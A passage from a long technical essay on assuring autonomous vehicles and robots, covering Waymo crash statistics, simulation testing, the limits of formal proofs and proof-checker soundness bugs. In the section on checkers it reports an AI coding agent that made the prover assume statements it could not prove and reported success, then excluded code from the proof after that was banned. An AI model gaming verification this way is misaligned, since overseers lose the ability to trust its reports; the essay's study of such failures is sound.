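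Luck can't explain a difference this large, because chance would usually move a count of 180 by no more than about 15 per cent either way. The comparison with human drivers is easier to question. Police never hear about many crashes between human drivers, so Waymo assumed that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported and raised the human injury rate to match. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. The human figure also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that beats the average driver may not beat a sober, attentive one. And when a taxi is empty, a crash has fewer people to injure. Waymo addresses this last point by counting crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, which happens whether or not the taxi is empty. Those crashes were also down by 82 per cent, with no adjustment for unreported crashes.

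An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's driverless cars crash less than human drivers overall. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, the cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile across four cities, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In one of those cities, Austin, they had a higher crash rate than human drivers, whereas Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes. The two results can both be right, because the institute used earlier years and counted a wider range of crashes. A single figure for how safe the cars are is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which crashes it covers.

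The crash record shows engineers where the cars' advantage over human drivers is large and where it is small, which no proof about a decision-maker could show. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, about half of all their injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 169. The figures don't show who hit whom or why, but engineers can use them to decide which kinds of crash to investigate.

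The record still provides almost no evidence about deaths. The total of 271.3 million miles is close to the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation, but that calculation assumes that nobody died and uses a death rate for all American roads. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries because it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. This may change fairly soon. If its cars were involved in deaths at a fifth of the rate Kalra and Paddock used, about 580 million miles would give a good chance of showing that the cars' rate is lower.

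Waymo also pools the 271 million miles across all its software and hardware releases, because dividing them up would leave too few crashes in each group to compare. Researchers have long done the same for features such as automatic emergency braking, and it's a reasonable way to measure how the service has affected road safety so far. But the pooled results are much weaker evidence about the version that Waymo will install next month.

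A hypothetical company that drives 5 million miles a week and changes its software every six weeks would collect 30 million miles on each version. That is plenty for comparing injury rates. For deaths, 30 million miles without one would give an upper bound of 10 per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate, and the count would start again with the next version.

In practice, most of the software survives from one version to the next, so miles driven on earlier versions must count for something, but nobody can say how much. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a change meant to fix one fault can introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. They thought the only way to become confident in a fix was to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure caused by the fix. Proof has an advantage here, because the checks that Dennis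 and colleagues ran on their car programs took less than half an hour each, so engineers could repeat them for every version.

Waymo has the longest driverless record of any company, but it decides whether a new version is safe enough before release, using a set of approval guidelines and a safety case. It uses the crash figures later to check whether that process works, so it doesn't rely on its driving record alone.

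The record also doesn't cover some situations. Waymo's comparison covers city streets, because its cars have driven relatively few miles on freeways. Analysts have raised a similar limitation, that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

If several driverless cars drove into a stretch of freeway closed for construction without hitting anything, supporters of whole-system testing could point out that driving on a real road had revealed a problem that the approval process let through. Critics could reply that hundreds of millions of miles on city streets had not revealed it, and that it would never appear in a count of injuries. The incident would also cast doubt on the assumption that trials are independent. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place, so sending a thousand cars past a thousand ordinary roadworks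 is a weak test of how they would handle an unusual one.

### Getting more trials out of a simulator

Most miles are uneventful, so developers can save time by testing only the difficult moments. Suppose another driver cuts dangerously close in front of a car once every 10,000 miles. If the car gets through 30,000 such cut-ins without a crash, the upper bound on its crash rate is 3/30,000, or one crash per 10,000 cut-ins, which is equivalent to one per 100 million miles. The car would have to drive 300 million miles on the open road to meet that many cut-ins.

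The saving depends on knowing how often dangerous cut-ins happen, and on testing the same mixture of mild and severe ones that the car will meet. The result also covers only crashes that follow a cut-in, so developers must identify every other kind of dangerous situation and run a similar test for each. A list of scenarios, like an environment model, contains only what somebody thought to include, so this approach loses some of the advantage of physical trials.

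The list can be drawn from real accidents. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) reconstructed the fatal crashes within its scope that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and simulated what Waymo's software would have done in them. In the simulations, Waymo's car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

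The result was encouraging in 2021, and so is the injury record since then. But the list contained only situations that human drivers had handled badly. Some of these should be easy for a computer, which can't be drunk or distracted by a phone. A list of human crashes is much less likely to include situations that are easy for people but hard for a computer, such as, perhaps, following a police officer's hand signals. Developers can add such cases once they have seen them, which is another reason to keep driving real cars on real roads.

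Simulation can also run trials much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that the time saved depends on how often a system receives an input. A flight control system takes in new data about ten times a second, so if each input takes a tenth of a second to test, simulation saves no time and testing still takes more than a million years. At the same testing speed, it would take 1,900 years for a system that receives one input a minute and 16 months for one that receives one input a day.

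Butler and Finelli didn't expect this to help much with the control software they were concerned with. Slower systems usually do more work on each input, they warned, and each answer has to be checked. But it could help with the layered robots that Fisher and his colleagues favour, because the decision-maker in such a robot makes a choice only now and then, while the control layer works continuously. If the robot makes one decision a minute, each test takes a tenth of a second, and each decision is treated as an independent trial, their calculation implies that 10,000 computers could complete a long enough run without failures in about seven months. So the part of the robot that is easiest to prove correct is also the easiest to test. Tests of the complete robot, with its motors and surroundings, are far harder to speed up.

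Computers have become much cheaper since 1993, and when Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument from that year in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they agreed that very long tests on simulated hardware had become feasible. They thought the number of trials was therefore no longer always the main source of doubt. Engineers now had to worry more about the equipment that runs the tests and about the oracle, which is whatever decides if each run passed. An oracle that checked only for collisions, for example, would pass a car that drove into a construction closure without hitting anything.

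A simulator's physics can also be inaccurate. Chur and colleagues list friction, the way materials deform and sensor noise among the reasons simulated robots behave differently from real ones. Researchers still rely heavily on simulation because it is cheap and nobody gets hurt. Of the papers that Chur and colleagues classified by test environment, 43 were about simulation and 13 about real-world testing.

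The effect of these errors on the statistics is easy to write down. Let p be the chance of a crash in a real cut-in, q the chance of a crash in the simulated version, and e the chance that a real cut-in ends in a crash although its simulated version does not. Then

p ≤ q + e

Each clean run in the simulator lowers the upper bound on q but doesn't change e. With 30,000 clean simulated cut-ins, q is at most about 1 in 10,000. But if the simulator misses a crash in 1 out of every 1,000 cut-ins, perhaps because it makes wet roads too grippy, the real crash rate could be eleven times that bound. Another million simulated runs would make the result look more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

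Engineers can measure e by staging the same cut-ins with a real car and comparing the outcomes, but the 3/n rule applies to these comparisons too. To show with 95 per cent confidence that e is below 1 in 10,000, they would need 30,000 physical cut-ins in which the simulator never missed a crash, as many physical trials as the simulator was meant to replace.

Engineers can learn much more from each test by comparing measurements instead of just checking for a crash. For example, they might find that the simulated car and the real one stop within a few centimetres of each other in a hundred braking tests. But they then need an argument that a few centimetres don't matter, and that the two would still agree in conditions too dangerous to stage. This argument comes from physics and engineering judgement, and more trials can't replace it.

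Doubt about a simulator's accuracy applies mainly to the runs that pass. When a simulated car crashes, engineers can replay the run, find the cause and check on a test track whether a real car would do the same. A simulator with poor physics will produce some false alarms, but it may still reveal a fault that would not have appeared on the road for years.

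## What a proof about the decision-maker leaves uncertain

One way to find out how much certainty a proof gives is to look for faults in software already proved correct. Researchers have done this for several kinds of program, though none of them controls a robot.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system runs on several computers at once and keeps its data consistent when some of them fail. The researchers read the code, ran it while a tool duplicated network packets and made disk operations fail, and found 16 faults, which they reported to the developers.

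| Where the fault lay | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | An assertion that was true whatever the program did |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool that reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Unproved code around the proved program | 11 | A server that crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| The proved protocols | 0 | |

The protocols, the rules by which the computers agree with one another, are notoriously hard to program. During more than eight months of work, Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol faults and found none. The places where they did find faults all have counterparts in a robot. The beliefs in a robot's program can also be false, a problem their study didn't cover.

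### A correct proof of the wrong specification

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how AI coding agents wrote security software and proved properties of it. One program was for SSH, a standard way of connecting securely to another computer. It computed its encryption keys from several values, and the agent had put two of them in the wrong order. The prover accepted all 1,190 statements it had to check about this program, because none of them concerned the order. The fault appeared only when the program exchanged encrypted messages with OpenSSH, which other people had written.

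A robot's specification can be hard to get right. Winikoff (2010), in *Assurance of Agent Systems*, considered a robot that collects rubbish from a grid of squares and takes it to bins. The obvious specification is ◊clean, which means that the grid is eventually clean. This is too strong, because no program can clean a square that the robot can't reach, and also too weak, because it sets no time limit.

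Winikoff tried to repair the first problem by requiring success only where success is possible:

(S ∧ ∃a [a]G) ⇒ [P]G

The formula says that if some sequence of actions would achieve the goal from the starting situation, then running the program must achieve it. This requirement is too strong. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors and the robot may open only one. Opening the right door would win the prize, so the formula requires the program to win it, even though the program has no information about which door to choose. Winikoff believed that a correct formula exists, but it would have to represent the information available to the robot. To require the goal "reasonably soon" rather than "eventually", he suggested allowing the robot some multiple of the shortest possible time, which somebody would have to define for every layout of rubbish.

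Experts can also read the same requirement differently. One system that Fonseca and colleagues examined had code to discard duplicate requests. The researchers disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the system still passed verification. A bank using the altered version could deduct a withdrawal twice if the network delivered the request twice. The developers replied that, as they understood it, the consistency property they had proved didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once.

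Fonseca and colleagues also give the best defence of proof against this objection. With a proof, one programming mistake is no longer enough to cause a failure, because the developers must also make a matching mistake in the specification or the tools. That is a real improvement when different people write the program and the specification, but a smaller one when the same person or AI agent writes both from the same misunderstanding.

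Engineers can test a specification by breaking the program on purpose. For example, they could take the hospital robot's corrected reversing plan, delete the condition that nobody is near, and run the checker again. If the checker still found no violation, the specification would be too weak. This works for hazards that the programmer thought of, but it won't reveal a hazard missing from both the program and the specification.

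### False beliefs and missing inputs

Because Fisher's group states safety in terms of the program's beliefs, a robot can satisfy a proved safety property while it endangers someone. Suppose that "unsafe" means setting off towards a person, and compare the corridor with the program's beliefs:

- **Corridor:** a person is ahead, and the robot sets off.
- **Beliefs:** the way is clear, and the robot sets off.

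A checker can prove, for every combination of inputs, that the program never sets the robot moving when its inputs indicate that someone is ahead. But if dust covers the scanner and the program wrongly receives the input "the way is clear", the robot can still drive into someone. The proof is still correct, because that input was one of those it covered.

Winikoff's rubbish robot shows that a false belief can have varied results. He first proved informally that its program works, using a score for the work remaining. Each unit of rubbish the program believes is on the floor adds 1, and each unit the robot is carrying adds ½. Each unexplored square adds one more than the most rubbish any square could hold. Picking up, dropping and sensing all reduce the score, and the robot never moves twice in a row, so the score must reach zero. At zero, the program believes the grid is clean and the robot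 is empty.

This argument quietly assumes that the program's record of each square is either blank or correct. Winikoff ran the program with incorrect records and saw several kinds of failure. With a robot that can carry three units, they would look like this:

- The record shows 0 units and the square holds 3. The robot never goes there and finishes with the rubbish still on the floor.
- The record shows 1 and the square is empty. The robot tries to pick up the missing rubbish for ever.
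- The record shows 1 and the square holds 3. The robot picks up all three, the record becomes −2, and the program eventually halts with an error.
- The record shows 2 and the square holds 3. The record becomes −1, which the programmer happened to have used to mean "unknown", so the robot looks again and recovers.

A one-unit error in the robot's beliefs can therefore be harmless or trap the robot in an endless loop. Engineers can't assume that a small error in the beliefs will cause only a small error in behaviour.

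A checker could find the endless loop only if the environment model allowed the gripper to close on nothing. If the engineers assumed that every pickup succeeds, the checker would never try the case that causes the loop. AI tools don't yet remove this risk. According to *Specula* (2026), which concerns formal models of system code, AI often writes models that omit important behaviour and include states the real system never reaches.

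Fisher and his colleagues answer by leaving false beliefs to a separate analysis of the sensors. This is a fair division of the work, and it keeps the claim about the program true. But the proof then gives no certainty about the program's inputs, and someone standing in front of the robot needs those to be right too.

### The checker and the machine underneath

The program that checks a proof can itself be wrong. In one set of tools that Fonseca and colleagues examined, a build program read the verifier's report only as far as the line giving the number of errors, so it missed a later line reporting that the prover had crashed. The developers had also packaged the prover with incompatible libraries, which made it crash. With both faults present, the tools would approve any program. Neither fault was in the part of the software that reasons about proofs.

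Developers of proof checkers try to limit the code that people must trust to a small core. Lean, a programming language and proof checker, has such a core, but its developers had to fix it twice in July 2026. The first fault could let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, even a false one (Lean, 2026). Lean's next release, six days later, fixed another fault with the same effect.

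The second fault became known after Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The developers fixed it an hour after receiving a report, according to their account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A separately written checker didn't have this fault but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both.

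The compiler can make it possible to prove a false statement even when the core is sound. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function for cutting a piece out of a text. For an extremely large starting position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version gave the whole original. Using both, someone could prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction prove anything. This worked only because the proof relied on compiled code, which Lean lists as an extra assumption.

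An honest engineer is unlikely to stumble on faults like these, but an AI agent trying to get its work accepted might. When Philipp's agent couldn't prove some statements, it inserted a command that makes the prover assume them, then reported success. After Philipp banned this use of the command, the agent began excluding code from the proof instead.

Fisher's group checks decision-makers with AJPF, which gives somewhat less certainty than Lean does. When AJPF finishes its search without finding a violation, it doesn't produce a proof that a second, simpler program could check. The robot will also run the decision-maker on a different virtual machine from AJPF's, with an operating system and a processor that AJPF's check doesn't cover.

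The developers of seL4 have written down exactly what their own proof leaves out. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the central program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
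- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and its store of memory addresses correctly.
- Other devices don't overwrite the kernel's memory.
- The developers identified every condition needed for their treatment of virtual memory.
- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the model includes every channel through which they could. The developers know that it doesn't, since it leaves out timing.

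They reply that such a list is a strength, because a reviewer can concentrate on a few small items instead of many thousands of lines of code. On some processors, a tool also checks the compiled kernel against the source, so nobody has to trust the compiler. They consider a mistake by the prover much less likely than a false assumption.

Engineers can reduce what a proof leaves uncertain. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) proves properties of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, using its compiled bytes and a detailed model of the processor. The proof covers the start-up code, the assembly code and the devices that write directly to memory. It still depends on the proof checker and the hardware model being correct, and the work exposed a fault in the official processor model it started from.

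Their theorem limits what the computer may output but doesn't require it to output anything, so a computer that never produced any output would satisfy it. To show that the real system responds, Kaashoek and Zeldovich suggest running it in an emulator and typing a command. A robot that never moves would also satisfy many safety specifications.

### The code around the proof

Eleven of the 16 faults that Fonseca and colleagues found were in the layer connecting the proved program to its network, disk and memory. Five involved communication, three disk operations, and three limits on memory or message size. Nine of the 11 could make a server crash or hang. One system's proof assumed that the network never lost or duplicated messages, but the system used a kind of network connection that can do both. Its developers answered, correctly, that their guarantee holds whenever the communication properties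 assumed in the proof hold, but a customer's data could still be wrong when they don't.

A robot has a similar layer between its decision-maker and the rest of the machine. If a message about a person and a low battery arrives in two parts, the program may respond to the low battery before it receives the part about the person. A proof could cover this case, but only if the engineers allowed for the two beliefs arriving separately.

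One of the 11 faults arose closer to the proved program, in a function that the tools had generated from proved code. The function ran out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others. Its logic was correct, but the proof assumed unlimited memory.

The proved parts still did better than unproved software. Fonseca and colleagues reviewed 555 reported bugs in four widely used systems without proofs and found 12 in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unproved systems have many more features and users than the proved ones, which are research prototypes. But it is hard to dismiss the fact that such a long search found no protocol bugs in the proved systems.

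Tests of compilers provide similar evidence. Yang and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled them with 11 different compilers and compared the results. According to Fonseca and colleagues, this testing had found more than 325 bugs by 2011, including 11 in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. The wrong results from CompCert came from its unproved front end and from a gap in its model of the processor. Yang and colleagues found no faults in CompCert's proved optimisation stages after about six years of processor time, although every other compiler they tested had faults in its optimisation stages.

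kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a newer experiment, with far more runs, on a file-compression program that AI agents had written and proved. Another AI agent, which didn't know about the proofs, attacked the program by running it nearly 106 million times on altered files. It found no memory faults in the program's own code, but it found one in the Lean software that runs the program. It also crashed the program with a 156-byte file that had a stated size of exabytes. The crash was in the part that reads archive files, and nobody had proved anything about that part.

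Defenders of proof can fairly answer that engineers now know where to concentrate their tests. The layer that Fonseca and colleagues found faulty is usually a few hundred lines long. Their tests for the specification, the tools and this layer detect 13 of the 16 faults. They designed the tests after finding the faults, though, so this result is a poor guide to how many unknown faults the tests would catch.

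### Old arguments about proof

Computer scientists and philosophers were arguing about these limits long before anyone proved a whole kernel correct. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a proof because other mathematicians have read it, explained it to each other, simplified it and used its result, which tends to expose mistakes. The three concluded that proofs about programs couldn't earn trust this way, because they are so long and dull that hardly anyone reads them.

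The modern reply is that a machine can check the proof. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) says that once the statement is correct, only the existence of a proof matters, at least in theory. Kaashoek and Zeldovich don't inspect their proofs at all.

This works for the proof itself, but people still have to examine the specification and the checker. People found the second Lean fault through much the same process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described. Kumar published his false disproof, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small example, and the developers reviewed and fixed the core. A mistaken proof about a delivery robot, kept in a company's private files, might never get the attention that a disproof of a famous conjecture is bound to attract.

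The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can establish facts about a program as an abstract object, but that a running program is a physical process. In his view, no proof can guarantee how a physical machine will behave, because only observation can show that.

seL4's developers accept this. They write that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world", and add that testing doesn't protect a computer from a cosmic ray that alters its memory either. Engineers who calculate the load on a bridge are in the same position, and few people think that they should stop calculating.

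Fisher, Dennis and Webster answer Fetzer about the corridor by proving properties of the program's beliefs. They don't answer him about the robot's own computer, where the beliefs are electrical charges in a memory chip and a processor selects the plan. The step from the abstract program to the physical one is much smaller than the step from the program to the corridor. Engineers also have far more evidence about the first step, but that evidence comes from observation.

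In 2010 Winikoff made the more practical objection that verification of agents was "too narrowly focussed", because it compared a program with a specification and ignored the people and equipment around the program. He cited Donald MacKenzie's analysis of roughly 1,100 computer-related accidental deaths up to 1992. Faulty interaction between people and computers caused over 90 per cent of them, and physical faults such as electromagnetic interference caused about 4 per cent. Software faults caused no more than 3 per cent, or 30 deaths, and 28 of those came from a single failure of a Patriot missile-defence system.

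These figures support a wider search for hazards, but they are weak evidence about autonomous robots. They are more than 30 years old, and people made most of the important decisions in the systems they cover. When a program makes those decisions instead, some mistakes that investigators would have blamed on an operator become mistakes in the program. Winikoff gave verification a key role and didn't think testing alone was generally enough. He also wanted specifications to cover the human and organisational setting.

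### Cheaper proofs, harder specifications

Fisher warned Muehlhauser in 2014 that proof scaled poorly, and the seL4 project shows how much work it could take at the time. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. According to ImperialViolet, the team spent about ten times as long proving it as designing and building it.

AI has since greatly reduced the work involved. Kaashoek and Zeldovich finished their proof of xv6 in 102 days, including the time to invent the method. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and its designers had not planned for verification. The work uncovered 11 bugs in it. AI agents helped write about 1.6 million lines of proof, or roughly 240 for each line of the kernel. The researchers still had to design the overall plan and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents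 were about three times as long as their paper.

Smaller proofs can now be almost routine. ImperialViolet reports that several AI models could prove demanding properties of a decompression routine in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. Philipp spent about six hours supervising an AI agent's proof for one encryption program, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable one. That is a 40-fold saving in time, or about 20-fold once he counted review and preparing the agent's instructions. This is only one comparison, and the proof showed only that the program was free of errors such as overflows, not that it encrypted correctly.

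Completing a whole project is harder than proving most of its parts. In *Vero* (2026), GPT-5.5 met 87.3 per cent of the specifications for software projects when it wrote both the code and the proofs. If each project had 20 specifications and the failures were independent, GPT-5.5 would meet every specification in about 7 per cent of projects.

Writing the specification now looks like the harder job. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) prepared formal specifications for 500 real faults in Python software and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to repair them. Its unaided repairs passed all the hidden tests in 85.0 per cent of cases. Only 58.2 per cent also passed an audit that searched for inputs on which the repair behaved differently from the known correct one. This is good evidence in favour of proof, since many repairs that passed the tests were wrong.

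When Ma and colleagues gave the model a correct formal specification, the share of its solutions that passed the hidden tests rose to about 95 per cent. When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than it did unaided. In a separate trial of specification-writing, 56 per cent of its specifications passed an audit by other AI models. The specifications were usually right about the functions they covered, but the most common fault, found in 42.5 per cent of cases, was leaving out part of the required behaviour.

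Newer models may do better, and repairing Python code differs from specifying a robot. But a robot's specification could have the same kind of omission. Engineers might prove that a delivery robot never chooses to reverse towards a person but never write down a requirement about its lifting arm. Easier proofs also weaken one of Fisher's reasons for keeping the decision-maker small, since a large program may no longer take too much work to verify. Keeping it small still helps, because people have to read the specification and notice what is missing.

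### What remains certain

Suppose that AJPF finds no violation in the hospital robot's corrected program. Its engineers can be certain of a conditional statement. The program will never order the robot to reverse while it believes that a person is near, if:

1. AJPF explored every reachable state and checked the property correctly.
2. The robot runs the same program that AJPF checked.
3. The robot's virtual machine, operating system and processor execute that program correctly, with enough memory.
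4. The environment model allows every input that the program receives, at the moment when it arrives.

The engineers need three more conditions to conclude that the robot will never reverse into anyone:

5. The program believes that a person is near whenever one is, early enough to matter.
6. The control layer reverses the robot only when the program orders it to.
7. Nobody can step behind the robot after it has started to reverse, or it always stops in time.

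None of the seven follows from the proof. If the engineers' doubts about them are d₁ to d₇, expressed as probabilities, they can be sure of the final conclusion with a probability of at least

1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₇)

If the doubt about each condition is 1 per cent, that comes to 93 per cent. Repeating the proof with a second checker would reduce only d₁. To reduce d₅, somebody has to find out how often the scanner misses a person.

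## How the control layer is checked

When the hospital robot's program issues a stop command, the control layer has to bring the machine to rest. Fisher would let engineers simulate, test, verify or monitor this layer, and he claims no certainty about the result. Some researchers go further and prove that the motion itself is safe, as long as the world behaves as their equations describe.

### Why a computer can't try everything

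AJPF could check the hospital robot's program because the program had at most 10 states between cycles. A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so they have infinitely many possible values. Rounding makes the number of combinations finite but very large. If engineers round the robot's position in a 50-metre corridor to the nearest centimetre, its speed (up to 2 metres per second) to the nearest centimetre per second, and its heading to the nearest degree, there are 5,000 × 200 × 360 = 360 million combinations. Checking them all could still miss a fault that occurs between the rounded values.

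The values also change with time, according to differential equations, which describe how fast each quantity changes. Because of noise, such as a wheel slipping or a gust pushing an aircraft, the same command can have different results. If a checker allows for the largest possible error at every step, the range of possible positions can keep growing until it includes collisions that would practically never happen.

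Engineers can describe the noise with probabilities instead. But Fisher objected in his 2021 talk that all probabilistic models of real environments are wrong, often very wrong, and that nobody knows how wrong. He considers evidence from such models weak because even small errors in them can have huge effects when the feedback control is complex. This supports his decision to claim certainty only for the decision-maker. It also supports testing the real robot, because the test then includes real wheel slip and doesn't depend on a model of it.

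Engineers who want to model decisions and motion together usually build a hybrid automaton. Each state has equations of motion and a condition that must stay true while the model is in that state. Further conditions set the starting values when the model jumps to another state. For example, a robot might have a "drive" state, which applies while the wall is more than 3 metres away, and a "brake" state.

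A checking tool calculates every position and speed the robot could reach in "drive", and uses the values at the moment of the jump as starting values for "brake". If the robot later returns to "drive" at a different speed, the tool has to recalculate the range. Dennis and colleagues point out that engineers therefore often have to treat the whole system as a unit, and can reuse little of the work when they change one part.

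Complicated decisions make the problem much worse. Ten yes-or-no beliefs can combine in 1,024 ways, and each combination may need its own state. The tools usually work on linear hybrid automata, in which every condition is a list of linear inequalities that must all hold, so a rule containing "or" needs several states. Even ordinary braking can't be modelled exactly, because the distance to the wall shrinks at a rate equal to the robot's speed, which changes as it brakes, and a linear hybrid automaton can't make one quantity's rate of change depend on another varying quantity.

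Engineers often get round this by modelling the decision-making as a free choice to drive or brake at any moment. The tool may then report collisions that the real program would have prevented. Dennis and colleagues instead keep the real program and replace the motion with assumptions.

### A satellite and its assumptions

A satellite study by Dennis and colleagues shows how those assumptions work. A satellite in low Earth orbit passes over a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes at a time, so it has to deal with many faults alone. The researchers wrote a decision-making program for satellites that fly in formation. Each satellite had thrusters on three axes, with two fuel lines per thruster, and the program could switch lines if one burst.

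The researchers first tested the system in simulation, where a program called a "gremlin" caused hardware failures, and in a laboratory, where people could push model satellites off course. They then checked the decision-maker with AJPF, which found cases that the decision-maker didn't handle. For example, a thruster might break again after the decision-maker had repaired it, or a new failure might be reported after it had already abandoned the manoeuvre. The researchers added plans for these cases.

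The check couldn't show that a satellite would reach its place in the formation, because that depends on the thrusters. Fisher, Dennis and Webster deal with this by giving the physical part of the argument to control engineers, who might prove separately that

A go_to_path ⇒ ◊on_path

If the program orders a move to the path, the satellite eventually reaches it. The whole argument then has three parts:

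1. Control engineers justify the formula above, and a similar one for staying on the path.
2. Sensor engineers show that the program believes it is on the path exactly when it is.
3. The model checker shows that, if those assumptions hold, the program's choices eventually bring the satellite to the path and keep it there.

Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part of a system comes with a guarantee that holds if the other parts work as assumed, and the guarantees combine into a conclusion about the whole. This saves a great deal of work because engineers don't have to include the satellite's orbit in the model checker.

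Dennis and colleagues' results show how much the conclusion depends on the assumptions.

| What the engineers assume | What the program eventually believes | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrusters never fail; planning and manoeuvres succeed | It is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| Any thruster may fail; planning succeeds | It is holding its position, or it has a broken thruster | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
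| Only one thruster may fail, and it is always repairable; planning and manoeuvres succeed | It is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |

Fisher, Dennis and Webster couldn't extend the last result to all three thrusters, because the model became too large to build in a reasonable time. If a thruster can't be repaired at all, the guarantee is much weaker. They could still verify that the program would eventually either believe that it was permanently on the path or report a problem to ground control. That is useful to ground control, but it doesn't guarantee where the satellite will go.

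The assumption that the satellite will "eventually" reach the path has no deadline, so no test can refute it. If the satellite hasn't arrived after a week, it might still arrive the next week. To test the control layer, engineers need a stronger statement, such as "within 20 minutes". They also need the decision-maker not to interrupt the control layer during that time, because a satellite that receives a new destination every 10 minutes may never reach any of them. Fisher, Dennis and Webster found a related bug in which a message arriving at the wrong moment could make the satellite try to move to two places at once.

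Finally, the proof needs the assumption to be true every time, but testing can usually show only how often it is likely to be true. If each move succeeds 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that 50 moves all succeed is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. Dennis and colleagues recognised this problem and wanted to extend their method to conclusions that hold with a stated probability.

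### Proving that a robot stops in time

André Platzer, a computer scientist who worked on these methods at Carnegie Mellon University, includes the motion in the proof. His *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes differential dynamic logic, a language in which a program can contain differential equations alongside ordinary instructions. The formula P → [α]Q means that if P is true at the start, Q is true after every possible run of the program α. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for this logic.

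Suppose the hospital robot is driving towards a wall at v = 2 metres per second. It can accelerate at up to A = 1 m/s² and brake at b = 2 m/s², and its controller makes a new choice at least every ε = 0.5 seconds. It could stop within v²/2b = 1 metre if it braked now. But if it accelerates until its next choice, it will

- travel vε + Aε²/2 = 1.125 metres,
- reach a speed of v + Aε = 2.5 metres per second, and
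- need another 2.5²/(2 × 2) ≈ 1.56 metres to stop.

The robot may accelerate only if the wall is at least about 2.69 metres away. A controller that checked only for the 1 metre the robot currently needs to brake would sometimes accelerate into the wall.

With d as the distance to the wall, and "safe" as the condition that d is at least the distance just calculated, the claim to be proved is:

`d ≥ v²/2b → [((a := −b ∪ (?safe; a := *; ?(−b ≤ a ≤ A))); t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε})*] d ≥ 0`

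The symbol ∪ means a choice. The robot either brakes or, if the "safe" test succeeds, picks any acceleration in its range. The part in braces contains the equations of motion, which run for at most ε seconds, and the final star means the whole cycle can repeat any number of times. The conclusion is that the robot never goes through the wall.

The proof relies on a condition that stays true through every cycle, here d ≥ v²/2b, which means that the robot has room to stop. KeYmaera X breaks the claim into smaller ones, such as one for each side of the choice, until only statements about arithmetic remain. The proof covers every speed, distance and positive value of A, b and ε, including the values between the rounded ones.

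The proof holds only while its equations are right. On a wet floor, the robot might brake at 1 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². If it started accelerating 2.7 metres from the wall, it would hit the wall at about 1.8 m/s. The engineers could make the proof cover wet floors by assuming the weaker braking from the start, but the robot would then need 4.25 metres of clear floor before it could accelerate, even when the floor was dry.

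Dennis and colleagues combined the two kinds of proof in their cruise control. Its distance rule came from a proof that Loos and colleagues had made with KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X.

I think combining the two proofs leaves a gap. Loos and colleagues' model also requires the following car to brake when the distance is no longer safe, unless it has already stopped. The program has a plan for braking, but the single-lane property that Dennis and colleagues report covers only acceleration. A program that held a steady speed while closing on a slower car would satisfy that property and could still crash. The gap looks easy to close with another property, but two correct proofs make a correct argument only if one proves everything that the other assumes.

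Neither kind of proof replaces the other. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that KeYmaera can produce stronger and more general results than model checking, but say that its proofs take time and skill and that complex decisions are cumbersome to write in its language. NASA's ICAROUS software for unmanned aircraft uses formally verified algorithms to avoid other aircraft and stay out of forbidden areas. Humphrey and Muñoz separately model-checked some of the logic that decides which part of the software is in charge (*Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, 2024).

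### What the method found in a real system

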